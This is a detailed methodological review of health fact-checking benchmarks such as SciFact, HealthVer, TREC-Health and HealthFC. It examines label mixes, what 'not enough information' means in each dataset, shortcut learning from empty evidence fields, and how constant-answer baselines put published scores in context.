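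If the predicted answer is wrong, selecting pages to match it can do considerably more harm than making no prediction. In 2022 one team submitted pairs of runs that apparently differed only in whether they used the team's predicted answers or the opposite ones. In one pair, the run with the opposite answers had a lower help score (0.109 versus 0.292) and a higher harm score (0.279 versus 0.097). A keyword search that didn't predict answers had a harm score of about 0.15.

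Compatibility as defined in 2021 depends on a prior decision that the treatment helps or doesn't, so it does not handle unsettled treatments well. An accurate page about cat's claw for sore joints would explain that the studies are too poor to support a conclusion. Assessors would record that it takes no side, so it could score at most 6, even from an excellent source. A page of low credibility that happened to agree with the organisers' answer would score at least 7. That order makes sense for ice on burns, but for cat's claw it would put the best page below a less credible one.

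### What an even split is good for

With 25 questions for each answer, a program that always answers "yes" gets 50%, so accuracy is easier to interpret than in BioASQ-7b. Systems are also tested on false claims as often as on true ones, so the true and false positive rates of the 2022 systems are based on equal numbers of questions. False claims deserve that much attention because participants in the user study in *Understanding and mitigating bias in online health search* tended to overestimate how well treatments work.

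With only 25 "no" questions, a system that gets 20 right could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere between about 61% and 91%. The retrieval scores use fewer topics than the official 50. In 2021 the assessors had time for only 35, and the organisers then left out three for which nobody had found a harmful page. In 2022 they assessed 45 and left out eight. The remaining 32 and 37 topics may not be evenly split between "yes" and "no".

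Two question sets with the same label mix can still differ in difficulty, so labels don't explain every difference in scores. Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024), in *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, tested four search engines and seven language models on the 150 questions from 2020 to 2022. With the prompt that generally worked best, GPT-4 answered 88% of the 2022 questions correctly but only 68% of the 2021 questions, although both sets are half "yes" and half "no". The researchers suspect that the 2022 set has fewer specialised questions. Newer models would presumably do better on both sets.

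In their search engine results, the page at any given rank gave no clear answer to an average of 15 to 20 of a year's 50 yes/no questions. The results were right 60% to 70% of the time if such pages count as failures, and 80% to 90% of the time if they are excluded. A benchmark with two labels has no category for pages without a clear answer, though a fact-checker that reads the web will often encounter them.

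### Where TREC-Health's 113 questions come from

The makers of TREC-Health wanted to answer consumer questions with ready-made search tools and language models, and they needed questions with known answers to test the result. Pugachev, Artemova and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Health Question Answering Using Off-the-Shelf Components*, took them from three places:

| Source | Yes | No | Total |
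|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TREC health tracks, 2019 and 2021 | 42 | 42 | 84 |
| Log of Yandex, a Russian search engine | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Health beliefs on Twitter | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Total | 61 | 52 | 113 |

The slight lean towards "yes" comes entirely from Twitter, where 12 of 14 beliefs turned out to be true. That is too few questions to draw conclusions about Twitter. The high share of true beliefs may depend on which ones the researchers could match to a paper, since two of their three sample questions include a PubMed article number. The three are "Can caffeine help people with asthma?" (yes), "Does aloe help for a runny nose?" (no) and "Does milk cause acne?" (yes). These are much closer to what a patient might ask than questions about papilin.

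The 2019 and 2021 tracks had 101 topics between them, so 17 are missing from TREC-Health. They are very probably the inconclusive topics from 2019. The 2021 track contributes 25 topics with each answer. If Pugachev and colleagues kept all of those, the other 34 topics in TREC-Health must come from 2019, 17 with each answer, which leaves 17 of that year's 51. An even three-way split of the 2019 topics into helpful, unhelpful and inconclusive would produce exactly these numbers. The researchers may have dropped some topics for other reasons, such as a lack of evidence in PubMed, or given some inconclusive ones a firm answer, but the numbers would then be unlikely to match an even split so exactly.

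If this is right, a third of the 2019 topics had no settled answer, and TREC-Health contains no unsettled claims because somebody removed those topics. They had labels, and most had a Cochrane review behind them, but the test allowed only two answers. The organisers chose the one-third share, just as they chose the even split in 2021, so it is no better as an estimate of what people ask.

Vladika and Matthes later attributed all of the questions to the two TREC tracks, but 29 of them, about a quarter, come from Yandex and Twitter, and 19 of those 29 have the answer "yes". Readers who rely on this attribution would assume that the set was designed to have an even split and that the TREC organisers checked every answer, but neither is true of those 29 questions. Vladika and Matthes also give the size of the set as 117 in one sentence and 113 in another. The larger number is presumably a slip,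 because their own counts of 61 and 52 add up to 113.

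## Datasets that pair a claim with a passage from a paper

In SciFact and several similar datasets, a verdict describes only how a claim relates to one piece of text, usually a paper's abstract, while a verdict in HealthFC or TREC-Health answers a health question as a whole. *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which introduced SciFact, explains this restriction. Deciding whether a scientific claim is true would take a systematic review by a team of experts, whereas one trained person can compare a claim with an abstract.

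Pairing each claim with a passage makes it practical to label thousands of examples, but someone has to find or write claims for every label and choose the passages. These choices can leave patterns that reveal the label. A model that learns these patterns can score well without comparing the claim with the passage, which researchers call shortcut learning.

### Claims written from citations

When scientists cite a paper, they usually state what it found. Wadden and colleagues asked annotators to write up to three short claims from each sentence of this kind, without seeing the cited abstract. Other annotators then compared the claims with the abstracts. For example, an abstract reporting that rapamycin extended the lives of adult *Drosophila* supports the claim that the drug slows ageing in fruit flies.

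Few scientists cite a paper for the opposite of what it found, so drawing claims from citations produces almost no refuted claims. An expert in language processing therefore wrote negated versions of existing claims for SciFact, avoiding obvious signs of negation such as "not". One refuted claim is that diets low in saturated fat harm infants' development, but in the study paired with it, the children on such a diet developed at least as well as the others. SciFact's 24% share of refuted claims depends on how many negations the expert wrote, so it doesn't measure how often scientists or patients are wrong.

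The annotators labeled 516 of the 1,409 claims NEI because they found nothing in the cited abstract that supported or refuted the claim. They read only abstracts, so the full paper may still support a claim with this label.

### Claims from searches, tweets and news

Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims*, built the HealthVer dataset from claims that people had really made, so they didn't have to invent false ones. They entered 80 common questions about COVID-19 into Bing and extracted 1,855 claims from the snippets in the results. For each question, they retrieved ten abstracts of coronavirus papers, marked the relevant statements and labelled each pair of claim and statement. The dataset has 14,330 pairs.

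In HealthVer, the same passage can have different labels when paired with different claims. For example, one passage mentions bats or pangolins as possible original hosts of the virus. It supports the claim that the virus may have come from those animals and refutes the claim that COVID-19 has no natural origin. When paired with the claim that the first known cases were in Wuhan, it is labeled neutral, which counts as NEI (not enough information).

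Two other datasets use claims from Twitter. Mohr, Wührl and Klinger (2022), in *CoVERT*, selected 300 tweets about causes and effects related to COVID-19. For each tweet, three crowdworkers who had studied biology, medicine or a related subject searched Google for a reputable source, and the majority verdict became the label. Agreement between the workers was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.44. A worker who found nothing within two minutes chose NEI. Mohr and colleagues also gave that label to two tweets on which all three workers disagreed. (An unrelated dataset in *Retrieval augmented scientific claim verification* has almost the same name, CoVERt, and consists of 15 claims about COVID-19 drugs.)

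*What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues, 2024) describes BEAR-FACT, a dataset of 1,448 claims extracted from medical tweets. Two trained annotators searched PubMed for evidence. The papers they found wholly or partly supported 62.4% of the claims and wholly or partly refuted 6.7%. The annotators labelled the remaining 30.9% "unverifiable" after reading the titles and abstracts of the first five search results and spending up to three minutes refining the search without finding usable evidence.

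The annotators also recorded whether they thought evidence existed. For 54% of the unverifiable claims, they couldn't tell. They were fairly or very confident that it existed for about 21%, and that it didn't for about 24%. The unverifiable label therefore covers failed searches, claims too vague to check, and possible gaps in research, and in most cases nobody knows which applies.

The 62.4% is also easy to misread because annotators could stop at the first suitable paper, so a single small study was enough for "supported". Medizin Transparent's reviewers would probably call many of these claims unsettled. The verdicts may also depend on who is searching. The two annotators agreed perfectly on a trial batch of ten claims, but when Wührl and colleagues gave ten claims to crowdworkers, kappa was 0.24 among lay people and 0.22 among people with medical training.

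*Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* (Kotonya and Toni, 2020) introduces PubHealth, a dataset of 11,832 claims from fact-checking websites, a site that reviews health news, and the health pages of Associated Press and Reuters. Each claim comes with a journalist's explanation instead of a passage from a paper. Kotonya and Toni write that most of the claims are false, but they count 6,176 true claims and 3,570 false ones. They also give incorrect totals of 1,526 claims labelled "mixture" and 299 labelled "unproven"; the figures for the individual websites add up to 1,738 and 348.

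The table counts "true" and "false" in PubHealth as supported and refuted. The missing 14.7% in its row is "mixture".

| Dataset | Size | Supported | Refuted | NEI | What NEI means |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| SciFact | 1,409 claims | 39.5% | 23.9% | 36.6% | The cited abstract does not settle the claim |
| HealthVer | 14,330 pairs | 34.8% | 22.5% | 42.7% | The passage is neutral or irrelevant to the claim |
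| CoVERT | 300 tweets | 66.0% | 22.0% | 12.0% | Workers found no source in two minutes, or had no majority |
| BEAR-FACT | 1,448 claims | 62.4% | 6.7% | 30.9% | Annotators found no usable paper in a short PubMed search |
| PubHealth | 11,832 claims | 52.2% | 30.2% | 2.9% | Journalists considered the claim unproven |

CoVERT and BEAR-FACT both contain medical tweets, but "not enough information" (NEI) makes up 12% of labels in CoVERT and 31% in BEAR-FACT. CoVERT's workers could accept any reputable web page, while BEAR-FACT's annotators needed a paper, which probably explains much of the difference. In HealthFC, NEI requires an expert to have searched thoroughly and judged the research too weak. PubHealth's "unproven" comes closest to this, but it is PubHealth's rarest label. The other four datasets don't require such a search and judgment for NEI.

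### An empty field that gives away the label

SciFact's annotators marked evidence sentences only for supported and refuted claims, so the evidence field is empty for NEI claims. *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (Kumar, June 2026) shows how training on data in this form affects models.

Kumar trained three small language models (Phi-3-mini, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B) and BioLinkBERT, a biomedical text classifier, on 1,008 examples from SciFact. Each example consisted of a claim, the marked evidence and the label. The evidence field was empty in all 243 NEI examples and none of the other 765, so a model could identify NEI examples by checking whether the field was empty. All four models reached an F1 of 100 for NEI on the test examples.

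These training examples reasonably use the label "not enough information" when there is no evidence to read, but they don't train a system to recognize when a passage fails to settle the claim. A system that searches PubMed needs that ability because it will nearly always retrieve something.

Kumar also trained the same models on 1,008 pairs from HealthVer, whose NEI pairs do have a passage, and tested every model on both datasets. The table gives macro F1, except in the fourth column.

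| Model | Trained on SciFact, tested on SciFact | Trained on SciFact, tested on HealthVer | F1 for NEI in that test | Trained on HealthVer, tested on HealthVer | Trained on HealthVer, tested on SciFact |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BioLinkBERT | 87.5 | 31.5 | 0.3 | 62.4 | 53.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 86.4 | 36.0 | 8.0 | 65.1 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.8 | 43.2 | 27.5 | 53.6 | 37.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 88.4 | 44.4 | 20.1 | 65.2 | 69.3 |

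The clearest evidence of the shortcut comes from HealthVer's test set, where BioLinkBERT, after training on SciFact, labelled only one of the 727 NEI pairs correctly. It labelled 647 "supported" and 79 "refuted". A health fact-checker with this fault would often tell users that a claim is supported because it had found a paper on the same subject.

Kumar argues that the collapse happens in only one direction, which would rule out a difference in subject matter as the cause. The overall scores are weak support for this because SciFact is the easier test. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model not trained on either dataset in this study, scored 85.6 on SciFact and 53.2 on HealthVer. It is fairer to compare each transferred model with one trained on the dataset used for the test. By that measure, Mistral loses 21 points going from SciFact to HealthVer and 19 in the other direction, while Qwen loses 10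 and 49. The NEI scores support the shortcut much better than the difference between the two directions does.

After training on HealthVer, Mistral scored 74.3 for NEI on SciFact, slightly below the 75.3 for BioLinkBERT, which had ten times as much training data. Kumar's introduction instead compares Mistral's 74.3 with 60.8, which is BioLinkBERT's macro F1.

The empty fields also affect how the models rank. One of the study's main results is that Mistral beats GPT-4o on SciFact, 88.4 to 85.6. Averaged over only the supported and refuted labels, GPT-4o leads by about 87 to 83, so Mistral's overall lead comes entirely from the NEI examples. Mistral also beats GPT-4o on HealthVer, where the empty fields can't be the reason.

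Preparing the data also changed the label mix. Kumar split 1,261 examples between training and validation, although SciFact has only 809 training claims. Presumably a claim with several pieces of evidence appears several times, while an NEI claim, which has none, appears once. This would explain why NEI makes up 24% of the examples but 38% of the original training claims.

Kumar describes the flaw as previously unreported, but Sarrouti and colleagues had pointed out the missing evidence in 2021 when they explained why HealthVer's neutral pairs include a passage. Wadden and colleagues had also avoided the problem in their own system. Each NEI claim in SciFact still has a cited abstract, and they filled the gap with the sentences from it that were most similar to the claim. Kumar's new finding is how much damage leaving the evidence field empty does. A SciFact score is hard to interpret unless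 researchers report what their model received for NEI claims.

### When each label comes from a different source

In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (November 2026), Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar dealt with SciFact's missing evidence by replacing its "not enough info" (NEI) claims with claims from CliniFact, a dataset about clinical trials.

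Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset for evaluating clinical research claims in large language models*, generated CliniFact's claims automatically from the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. The claims follow a template. One, for example, begins "cilostazol is non-inferior or equivalent to aspirin" and then gives an outcome and a time frame. Each claim comes with an abstract that the trial's researchers listed in the registry. If the abstract reports the trial's results, the label is "evidence" when the result was statistically significant and "inconclusive" when it was not. If the abstract only gives background, the label is NEI. CliniFact has no label for refuted claims.

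This procedure produced 8,196 NEI pairs and 985 pairs with other labels. Zhang and colleagues kept only 985 of the NEI pairs, which cut the NEI share from 89% to 50%. Reviewers then checked the test set by hand and agreed with 80% of the automatic labels.

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues left out CliniFact's inconclusive claims because their system had no such label. Their benchmark has this composition:

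| Source of the claims | Support | Contradict | Not enough evidence | All labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SciFact | 296 | 152 | 0 | 448 |
| CliniFact | 562 | 0 | 1,025 | 1,587 |
| Both | 858 | 152 | 1,025 | 2,035 |

The two sources are easy to tell apart because SciFact claims are short sentences and CliniFact claims follow long templates. A program that labeled every SciFact claim "support" and every CliniFact claim "not enough evidence" would be right on 296 + 1,025 of the 2,035 claims, or 65%, without reading any evidence. Its macro F1 would be 0.41, compared with 0.22 for a program that labeled every claim "not enough evidence". A model trained on this benchmark could do better still by learning which label never occurs in each source, leaving only two to choose from.

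Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues didn't train the models on the benchmark, so the models had no opportunity to learn the pattern. The best one, Qwen3 8B, reached a macro F1 of 0.79, far above what the source alone would give. But the design makes it hard to say why a model fails. All the claims labelled "not enough evidence" (NEI) come from CliniFact, so when a natural language inference model recognised only 5% of them, the cause could have been the label or the unfamiliar template. The researchers mainly blame their method of combining sentences, which ignored the scores for "neutral" and would cause trouble with NEI claims from any source.

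The same problem affects their test of a cautious rule that answers "not enough evidence" whenever the NLI model and the language model disagree. The rule lowered accuracy by 17 to 19 points on SciFact claims and by only 1 to 3 points on CliniFact claims. No SciFact claim in the benchmark has the "not enough evidence" label, so the rule could never correct a mistake on those claims. It might have done better if the researchers had kept the 284 SciFact claims they removed for having no marked evidence. They acknowledge that differences between the two sources may explain some of their results.

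PubHealth has a milder version of this fault. Kotonya and Toni labelled every headline from Associated Press and Reuters "true", assuming the agencies had verified it. These 4,103 headlines make up two-thirds of the true claims. Guessing the most common label for each website would be 65% accurate, compared with 52% for always answering "true". A model can exploit this without the website's name, because a claim such as "Families tell U.S. lawmakers of heparin deaths" is recognisable as a headline.

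### Tests that expose shortcuts

The simplest test is to give the model the claim without the evidence. Any accuracy above guessing must then come from the claim's wording or what the model already knows. In SciFact, a claim-only model reached 44.5% accuracy, while always choosing the most common label would give 41%. Wadden and colleagues reasonably conclude that the negated claims contain no obvious giveaways. In HealthVer, a claim-only model was right on 50.0% of pairs, compared with 80.7% when it also had the passage. Always answering "neutral" would give 40%, so the claims offer some clues. In HealthFC, a claim-only model did only slightly better than guessing.

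A claim-only test can't detect SciFact's empty evidence fields, but researchers can find them by hiding the claim and showing a model only the evidence. Wadden and colleagues did this after filling the empty fields with text, and accuracy was still 53.3%, higher than with the claim alone. With the fields left empty, as Kumar used them, a model could identify every NEI example in such a test.

Wührl and colleagues trained a model to predict from the claim alone whether their annotators would find evidence. Its F1 for verifiable claims was 0.82, which they call reliable. A program that called every claim verifiable would score about the same, because 69% of BEAR-FACT's claims are verifiable. The model identified only 18% of the unverifiable claims.

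Another test keeps the claim but changes the evidence so that the correct verdict changes. A model that ignores the evidence gives the same verdict both times and gets only one right. *SciClaimEval* (2026) includes such pairs, made by altering figures from scientific papers. On the largest group, which has 98 pairs, OpenAI's o4-mini had a macro F1 of 74 but was right on both versions in only 51% of pairs. Guessing between two labels would get both right in 25% of pairs. A related test in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) keeps the claim and text the same, swaps the label that marks a source as more or less trustworthy, and checks whether the verdict follows the label. HealthVer's reused passages allow the reverse of the first test, changing the claim while keeping the evidence the same.

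Claims with several parts need their own test. According to *When Verification Fails* (2026), models that do very well on existing benchmarks often check only the most prominent part of a claim and accept the whole claim if that part holds. HealthVer's labelling rules encourage this. If a passage supported one part of a claim and was neutral on the rest, annotators labelled the pair "supported". For example, a passage that showed a benefit from vitamin D and was neutral on vitamin C would be labelled as supporting the claim that vitamins C and D help the body fight COVID-19.

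Testing a model on a different dataset can reveal a shortcut that its makers hadn't thought of. In an early test of this kind, Sarrouti and colleagues trained the language model BERT on SciFact and measured a macro F1 of 36.6 on HealthVer, compared with 73.5 after training on HealthVer itself. The cause of a low score is unclear, because the subject, the wording, the meaning of the labels and the amount of training data all change at once.

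Scores for each label narrow down the possible causes, as BioLinkBERT's single correct NEI verdict shows, and they also help within one dataset. A model that Mohr and colleagues trained on CoVERT's evidence seldom predicted NEI, because tweets with that label had no evidence and so were not in its training data. Wührl and Klinger (2022), in *Entity-based Claim Representation Improves Fact-Checking of Medical Content in Tweets*, excluded those tweets from their tests.

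The most direct test for SciFact would be to fill the empty fields with sentences from the cited abstracts, retrain the models and check whether they then recognise NEI pairs in HealthVer. Kumar leaves remedies for the shortcut to future work.

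## What changes when claims without a settled answer are left out

Because "not enough information" (NEI) means something different in each dataset, some researchers remove all claims with that label before testing a system. In HealthFC, this removes 423 of the 750 claims, leaving 202 supported and 125 refuted. In their PubMed study, Vladika and Matthes call the full set HealthFC-3, after its three labels, and the reduced set HealthFC-2.

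HealthFC-2 still includes the questions about melatonin and vitamin C, but not the one about cat's claw. A system that tells people cat's claw eases sore joints therefore loses points on HealthFC-3 but not on HealthFC-2.

### Why researchers remove them

In their comparison of knowledge sources, Vladika and Matthes tested one system on four datasets and removed the claims labeled "not enough information" (NEI) from all of them. They explain that some datasets lack the label and the others define it in different ways. HealthFC lost 56% of its claims, SciFact 38%, CoVERT 12%, and PubMedQA, a set of questions generated from PubMed abstracts, 11%.

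Without the NEI (not enough information) claims, all four datasets have the same two labels and their scores measure the same task, so researchers can compare PubMed and Wikipedia as sources for a given kind of claim. They can also use HealthFC alongside BioASQ-7b and TREC-Health, which have no NEI claims.

Dropping the NEI label from SciFact also makes sense when a system searches all of PubMed. A SciFact claim is labeled NEI if the cited abstract doesn't settle it, but one of the other 20 million abstracts might. A system that found the right paper would then be marked wrong.

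That argument doesn't apply to HealthFC, where NEI reflects the state of the research and is the right answer whichever collection the system searches. Vladika and Matthes could have kept NEI for HealthFC and reported the result separately, as they did in the PubMed study. They acknowledge in their limitations that NEI is "an important label" and that future work should include it.

### How much of the gap comes from the extra label

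In the PubMed study, the system's macro F1 was 40.1 on HealthFC-3 and 62.9 on HealthFC-2 when it read only the top-ranked abstract. Adding a label lowers macro F1 even for a program that reads nothing, so the 23-point gap can't all be attributed to the unsettled claims being harder.

Consider a program that always gives the commonest label. If that label makes up a share *s* of the claims, the program has a recall of 1 and a precision of *s* on it, and an F1 of zero on every other label. With *k* labels, its score is:

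macro F1 = 2*s* / (*k*(1 + *s*))

For HealthFC-3, where 56.4% of claims are NEI, this gives 2 × 0.564 / (3 × 1.564) = 0.240, or 24.0 on a scale of 100. The table compares this baseline with the scores the PubMed system got when it read one abstract.

| Test set | Commonest label | Always that label | PubMed system | Difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HealthFC-3 | NEI, 56% | 24.0 | 40.1 | 16.1 |
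| HealthFC-2 | Supported, 62% | 38.2 | 62.9 | 24.7 |
| TREC-Health | Supported, 54% | 35.1 | 60.7 | 25.6 |
| BioASQ-7b | Supported, 82% | 45.2 | 58.8 | 13.6 |

Going from two labels to three lowers the constant program's score by 14 points, so roughly 14 of the 23 points the system loses come from the scoring. The other nine are a rough estimate of how much harder the task becomes. The estimate falls to six points if the baseline is instead a program that guesses in proportion to the label mix, which scores 50 with two labels and 33 with three. The gap also depends on the settings, and shrinks to seven points when the system reads 100 abstracts instead of one.

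Even those six to nine points don't all come from unsettled claims, because the system also counts votes differently in the two tests. With two labels, NEI votes don't count and a tie goes to "refuted". When the system uses only one abstract and labels it NEI, no votes are left. If Vladika and Matthes applied their rule as they describe it, this zero-zero tie gives the verdict "refuted". A search that finds nothing useful would therefore be correct on all 125 refuted claims in HealthFC-2 but wrong on all of them in HealthFC-3, where the verdict would be NEI.

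The system's scores on BioASQ-7b and HealthFC-2 are only four points apart, but its lead over the baseline, the constant program, is nearly twice as large on HealthFC-2.

### Scores in the seventies from Wikipedia, PubMed and Google

The highest published scores for finding evidence on HealthFC-2, which are well above 62.9, are F1 scores for the "supported" label alone. A program that answered "supported" to every claim would get 76.4. In the comparison of knowledge sources, the system reached 76.5 with Wikipedia, 74.5 with Google and 72.0 with PubMed.

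The published precision and recall are enough to work out how the system labelled the refuted claims. With semantic search on Wikipedia, its recall was 92.6%, so it correctly labelled 187 of the 202 supported claims. Its precision was 65.2%, so it must have labelled 287 claims as supported, 100 of which were refuted claims. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation and are approximate.

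| Evidence | Precision | Recall | F1 for "supported" | Refuted claims called "supported" (of 125) | Macro F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PubMed, BM25 | 62.7 | 78.7 | 69.7 | 95 | 50 |
| PubMed, semantic search | 62.6 | 84.6 | 72.0 | 102 | 49 |
| Wikipedia, BM25 | 62.9 | 87.4 | 73.1 | 104 | 49 |
| Wikipedia, semantic search | 65.2 | 92.6 | 76.5 | 100 | 53 |
| Google snippets | 62.3 | 92.6 | 74.5 | 113 | 45 |
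| HealthFC's hand-picked sentences | 80.5 | 83.4 | 81.9 | 41 | 76 |
| None, always "supported" | 61.8 | 100.0 | 76.4 | 125 | 38 |

Tossing a coin for each claim would give a macro F1 of about 49. With BM25 on PubMed, the system labeled 79% of the supported claims and 76% of the refuted ones "supported", so its verdict carried almost no information. Vladika and Matthes note that the system over-predicts "supported" with Wikipedia, but they also write that the scores come remarkably close to those with hand-picked evidence. That is true of the F1 for "supported", where the best search is about five points behind, but on macro F1 it is more than 20 points behind.

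The other three datasets have the same problem. Always answering "supported" would score 79.4 on SciFact, 76.6 on PubMedQA and 85.7 on CoVERT. Only three of Vladika and Matthes's 20 results with retrieved evidence beat the constant answer. One is the 76.5 for Wikipedia. The other two are Google's scores on SciFact and PubMedQA, which they attribute to leakage, because Google could find the abstract that a claim came from.

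The choice of score also explains why two results for Google snippets differ by 30 points. Vladika and colleagues measured 44.4 in the original HealthFC tests, while the comparison of knowledge sources, which used a similar model, reports 74.5. The second result converts to a macro F1 of about 45, so the difference is not evidence that one system used the snippets better. The tests also differ in other ways, since the first model chose from three labels and had been trained on HealthFC.

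These numbers don't measure what the system would do with the 423 claims that Vladika and Matthes removed. It can only answer "supported" or "refuted", so it would be wrong about all of them, but wrongly answering "supported" is more dangerous. If the Wikipedia version called every unsettled claim "refuted", 187 of its 287 "supported" verdicts (65%) would still be right. If it called them all "supported", only 187 of 710 (26%) would be right. A score of 76.5 on HealthFC-2 is compatible with either outcome.

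### A test with almost nothing but supported claims

Unsettled claims can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove them. DeMarco (2026), in *Evaluating Factual Density in Multi-Source RAG*, proposes ranking documents by factual density and closeness in meaning to the question, weighted equally. To measure density, a language model extracts factual statements from each abstract and scores how precise and checkable they are. The density is the sum of these scores divided by the number of words, with a correction for the advantage this would give short abstracts.

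DeMarco tried this on a collection of 600 abstracts with a question about whether exercise reduces cardiovascular disease and mortality. The top five results were all Cochrane reviews, compared with two of five for ordinary semantic search. To check that the reviews were relevant to expert verdicts, DeMarco matched them to HealthFC claims. The reviews matched five claims, all labeled "supported", including "Is exercise an effective measure to combat depression?" The whole collection matched only seven claims, all of them also labeled "supported".

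A check like this can't reveal a false "supported", because it includes no claim for which that verdict would be wrong. This matters particularly for factual density, because DeMarco told the language model to discard hedged language when it extracted statements. A review that finds the trials too weak for a conclusion is full of hedged language, so it may get a low density and drop down the ranking. This would most affect people who ask about treatments like cat's claw, and a test on five supported claims about exercise and heart disease can't show whether it happens.

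DeMarco later added 200 summaries of clinical trials, which raised the number of matching claims to 11, of which eight were supported, two refuted and one NEI. The system gave the right verdict on four of the 11 with each of three ranking methods, while always answering "supported" would have been right on eight. The density ranking also placed fewer relevant documents in the top five than semantic search did. DeMarco calls for a larger test with balanced labels.

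The lack of NEI claims probably results from how DeMarco chose the claims. The study began with 50 HealthFC claims and kept those with a relevant document in the collection. Claims are often unsettled because few studies of them exist, so this rule tends to remove them. A random draw of 11 HealthFC claims would contain about six NEI claims on average, and one or none only about once in 600 draws. The subject matter may also have contributed, since much of the collection was about the heart, metabolism and exercise, which researchers have studied heavily.

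### How recent papers treat HealthFC's unsettled claims

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 keep all three labels, at least in their main test. Barone, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Evidence and Reasoning for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, retrieved sentences from PubMed abstracts, had a language model write a justification, and trained a classifier to predict the verdict from both. The classifier's F1 on HealthFC was 69.9, and the same table lists a score of 24.0 for always answering NEI.

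BioASQ-7b has only two labels, so they then removed the "not enough information" (NEI) claims for a second test, in which they trained the classifier on one dataset and tested it on another. This test is closer to real use, where questions differ from the training data, but it contains no unsettled claims.

Dhaini and colleagues kept the label too, but because they supplied HealthFC's hand-picked sentences, their scores measure reading comprehension.

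In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested web-search systems on all 750 HealthFC claims, including those labelled NEI. They dropped the NEI claims from SciFact because that label didn't fit their test. Their own system, OpenFC, is a small language model trained to decide when to search, when to open a page and when to stop and give a verdict.

Always answering NEI would be right on 56.4% of HealthFC claims, and only three of the 12 set-ups in the study did better: GPT-5.4 without web search (61.5%), OpenFC (57.3%) and a system called ClaimCheck (57.1%). The set-ups compare better on macro F1, where all of them beat the constant answer's score of 24.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 without web search had the lowest accuracy. It was right on 29.5% of claims, or 221, so it must have been wrong on at least 202 of the 423 NEI claims. None of those mistakes would count on HealthFC-2, which leaves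 out NEI claims. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

NEI claims were scarce in OpenFC's training data, making up 282 of 4,361 examples in the first stage and 556 of 7,483 in the second. All of them came from a dataset of general claims checked by fact-checking organisations, and none came from SciFact, the biomedical dataset used in the training. Wang and colleagues found that the training signal for NEI almost disappeared unless they gave those examples extra weight, so they weighted them by a factor of 1.5. OpenFC's accuracy on HealthFC rose from 40.4% after the first stage to 57.3% after the second, although the second stage changed several other things as well.

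Some researchers still leave out unsettled claims. In November 2026, Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues left CliniFact's "inconclusive" claims out of their benchmark. These made up almost a fifth of CliniFact (383 of 1,970).

### What a paper should report

A paper helps readers most by including the full table of counts, with the experts' verdicts in the rows and the system's in the columns. For HealthFC-3, the table has nine numbers, from which readers can calculate any of the scores discussed here. If a system has only two verdicts, its makers can still run it on the 423 unsettled claims and report how many it labels "supported".

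A paper that removes claims should report how many it removed, why, and how many remain for each label. It should also specify what the system outputs in a two-label test when it would otherwise have answered NEI, since changing those answers to "refuted" can raise the score.

The label counts need checking, because mistakes spread from one paper to the next. The HealthFC dataset paper gives 202 supported, 125 refuted and 423 NEI claims, which add up to the correct total of 750. In their PubMed study, Vladika and Matthes give 205, 122 and 433 in the text and 202, 125 and 433 in the table, both of which add up to 760. Barone and colleagues repeat the 433, but their baseline of 24.04 follows from 423, so the mistake is probably only in their table. They also swap the numbers of refuted and NEI claims in SciFact, and their training, validation and test sets for HealthFC add up to 753. These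 errors barely affect the scores, but they make it harder to tell which claims a study used.

Every score should appear next to the score for always giving the most common label, calculated with the same formula. In a table of macro scores, Barone and colleagues list 90.3 for always answering "true" on BioASQ-7b, but that is the F1 for "true" alone. The macro F1 is 45.2. Their system's score of 95.2 is 4.9 points above the first figure and 50 points above the second.

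A paper should explain what evidence accompanies the claims labelled "not enough information" (NEI). In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained the same model on several versions of SciFact that differed only in the passages paired with NEI claims. They tested it on 54 examples whose passages human annotators had judged relevant but insufficient to settle the claim. After training with unrelated passages, the model correctly labelled 22% of these examples NEI and labelled 57% "supported". After training with passages that shared many words with the claim but didn't settle it, the model labelled 69% NEI. Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how the NEI examples were made alongside the score. For HealthFC, that means stating whether the system read the reviewers' article, the hand-picked sentences or only the results of its own search.

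## Recalculating a score for a different mix of claims

A system's accuracy on one test set doesn't carry over to users who ask about a different mix of claims. Its true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) carry over better, though not perfectly. The TPR is the share of truly supported claims that the system labels "supported", and the FPR is the share of truly refuted claims that it gives the same label. From these two rates and the proportions of supported and refuted claims, readers can calculate the expected accuracy and the probability that a "supported" verdict is correct.

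### The formulas

Take a set of claims that all have a firm answer, and let *p* be the share that are supported. The system is right about a share TPR of the supported claims and a share 1 − FPR of the refuted ones, so:

accuracy = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × (1 − FPR)

A user who has just read "supported" needs a different number, the share of such verdicts that are right (the precision for that label). Supported claims with this verdict make up *p* × TPR of the whole set, and refuted claims with this verdict make up (1 − *p*) × FPR. Therefore:

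precision = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

The same relation is simpler in odds. Before the verdict, the odds that a claim is supported are *p* to 1 − *p*. A "supported" verdict multiplies them by TPR / FPR. If the two rates are equal, the multiplier is 1 and the verdict is uninformative.

### Two runs from TREC 2022

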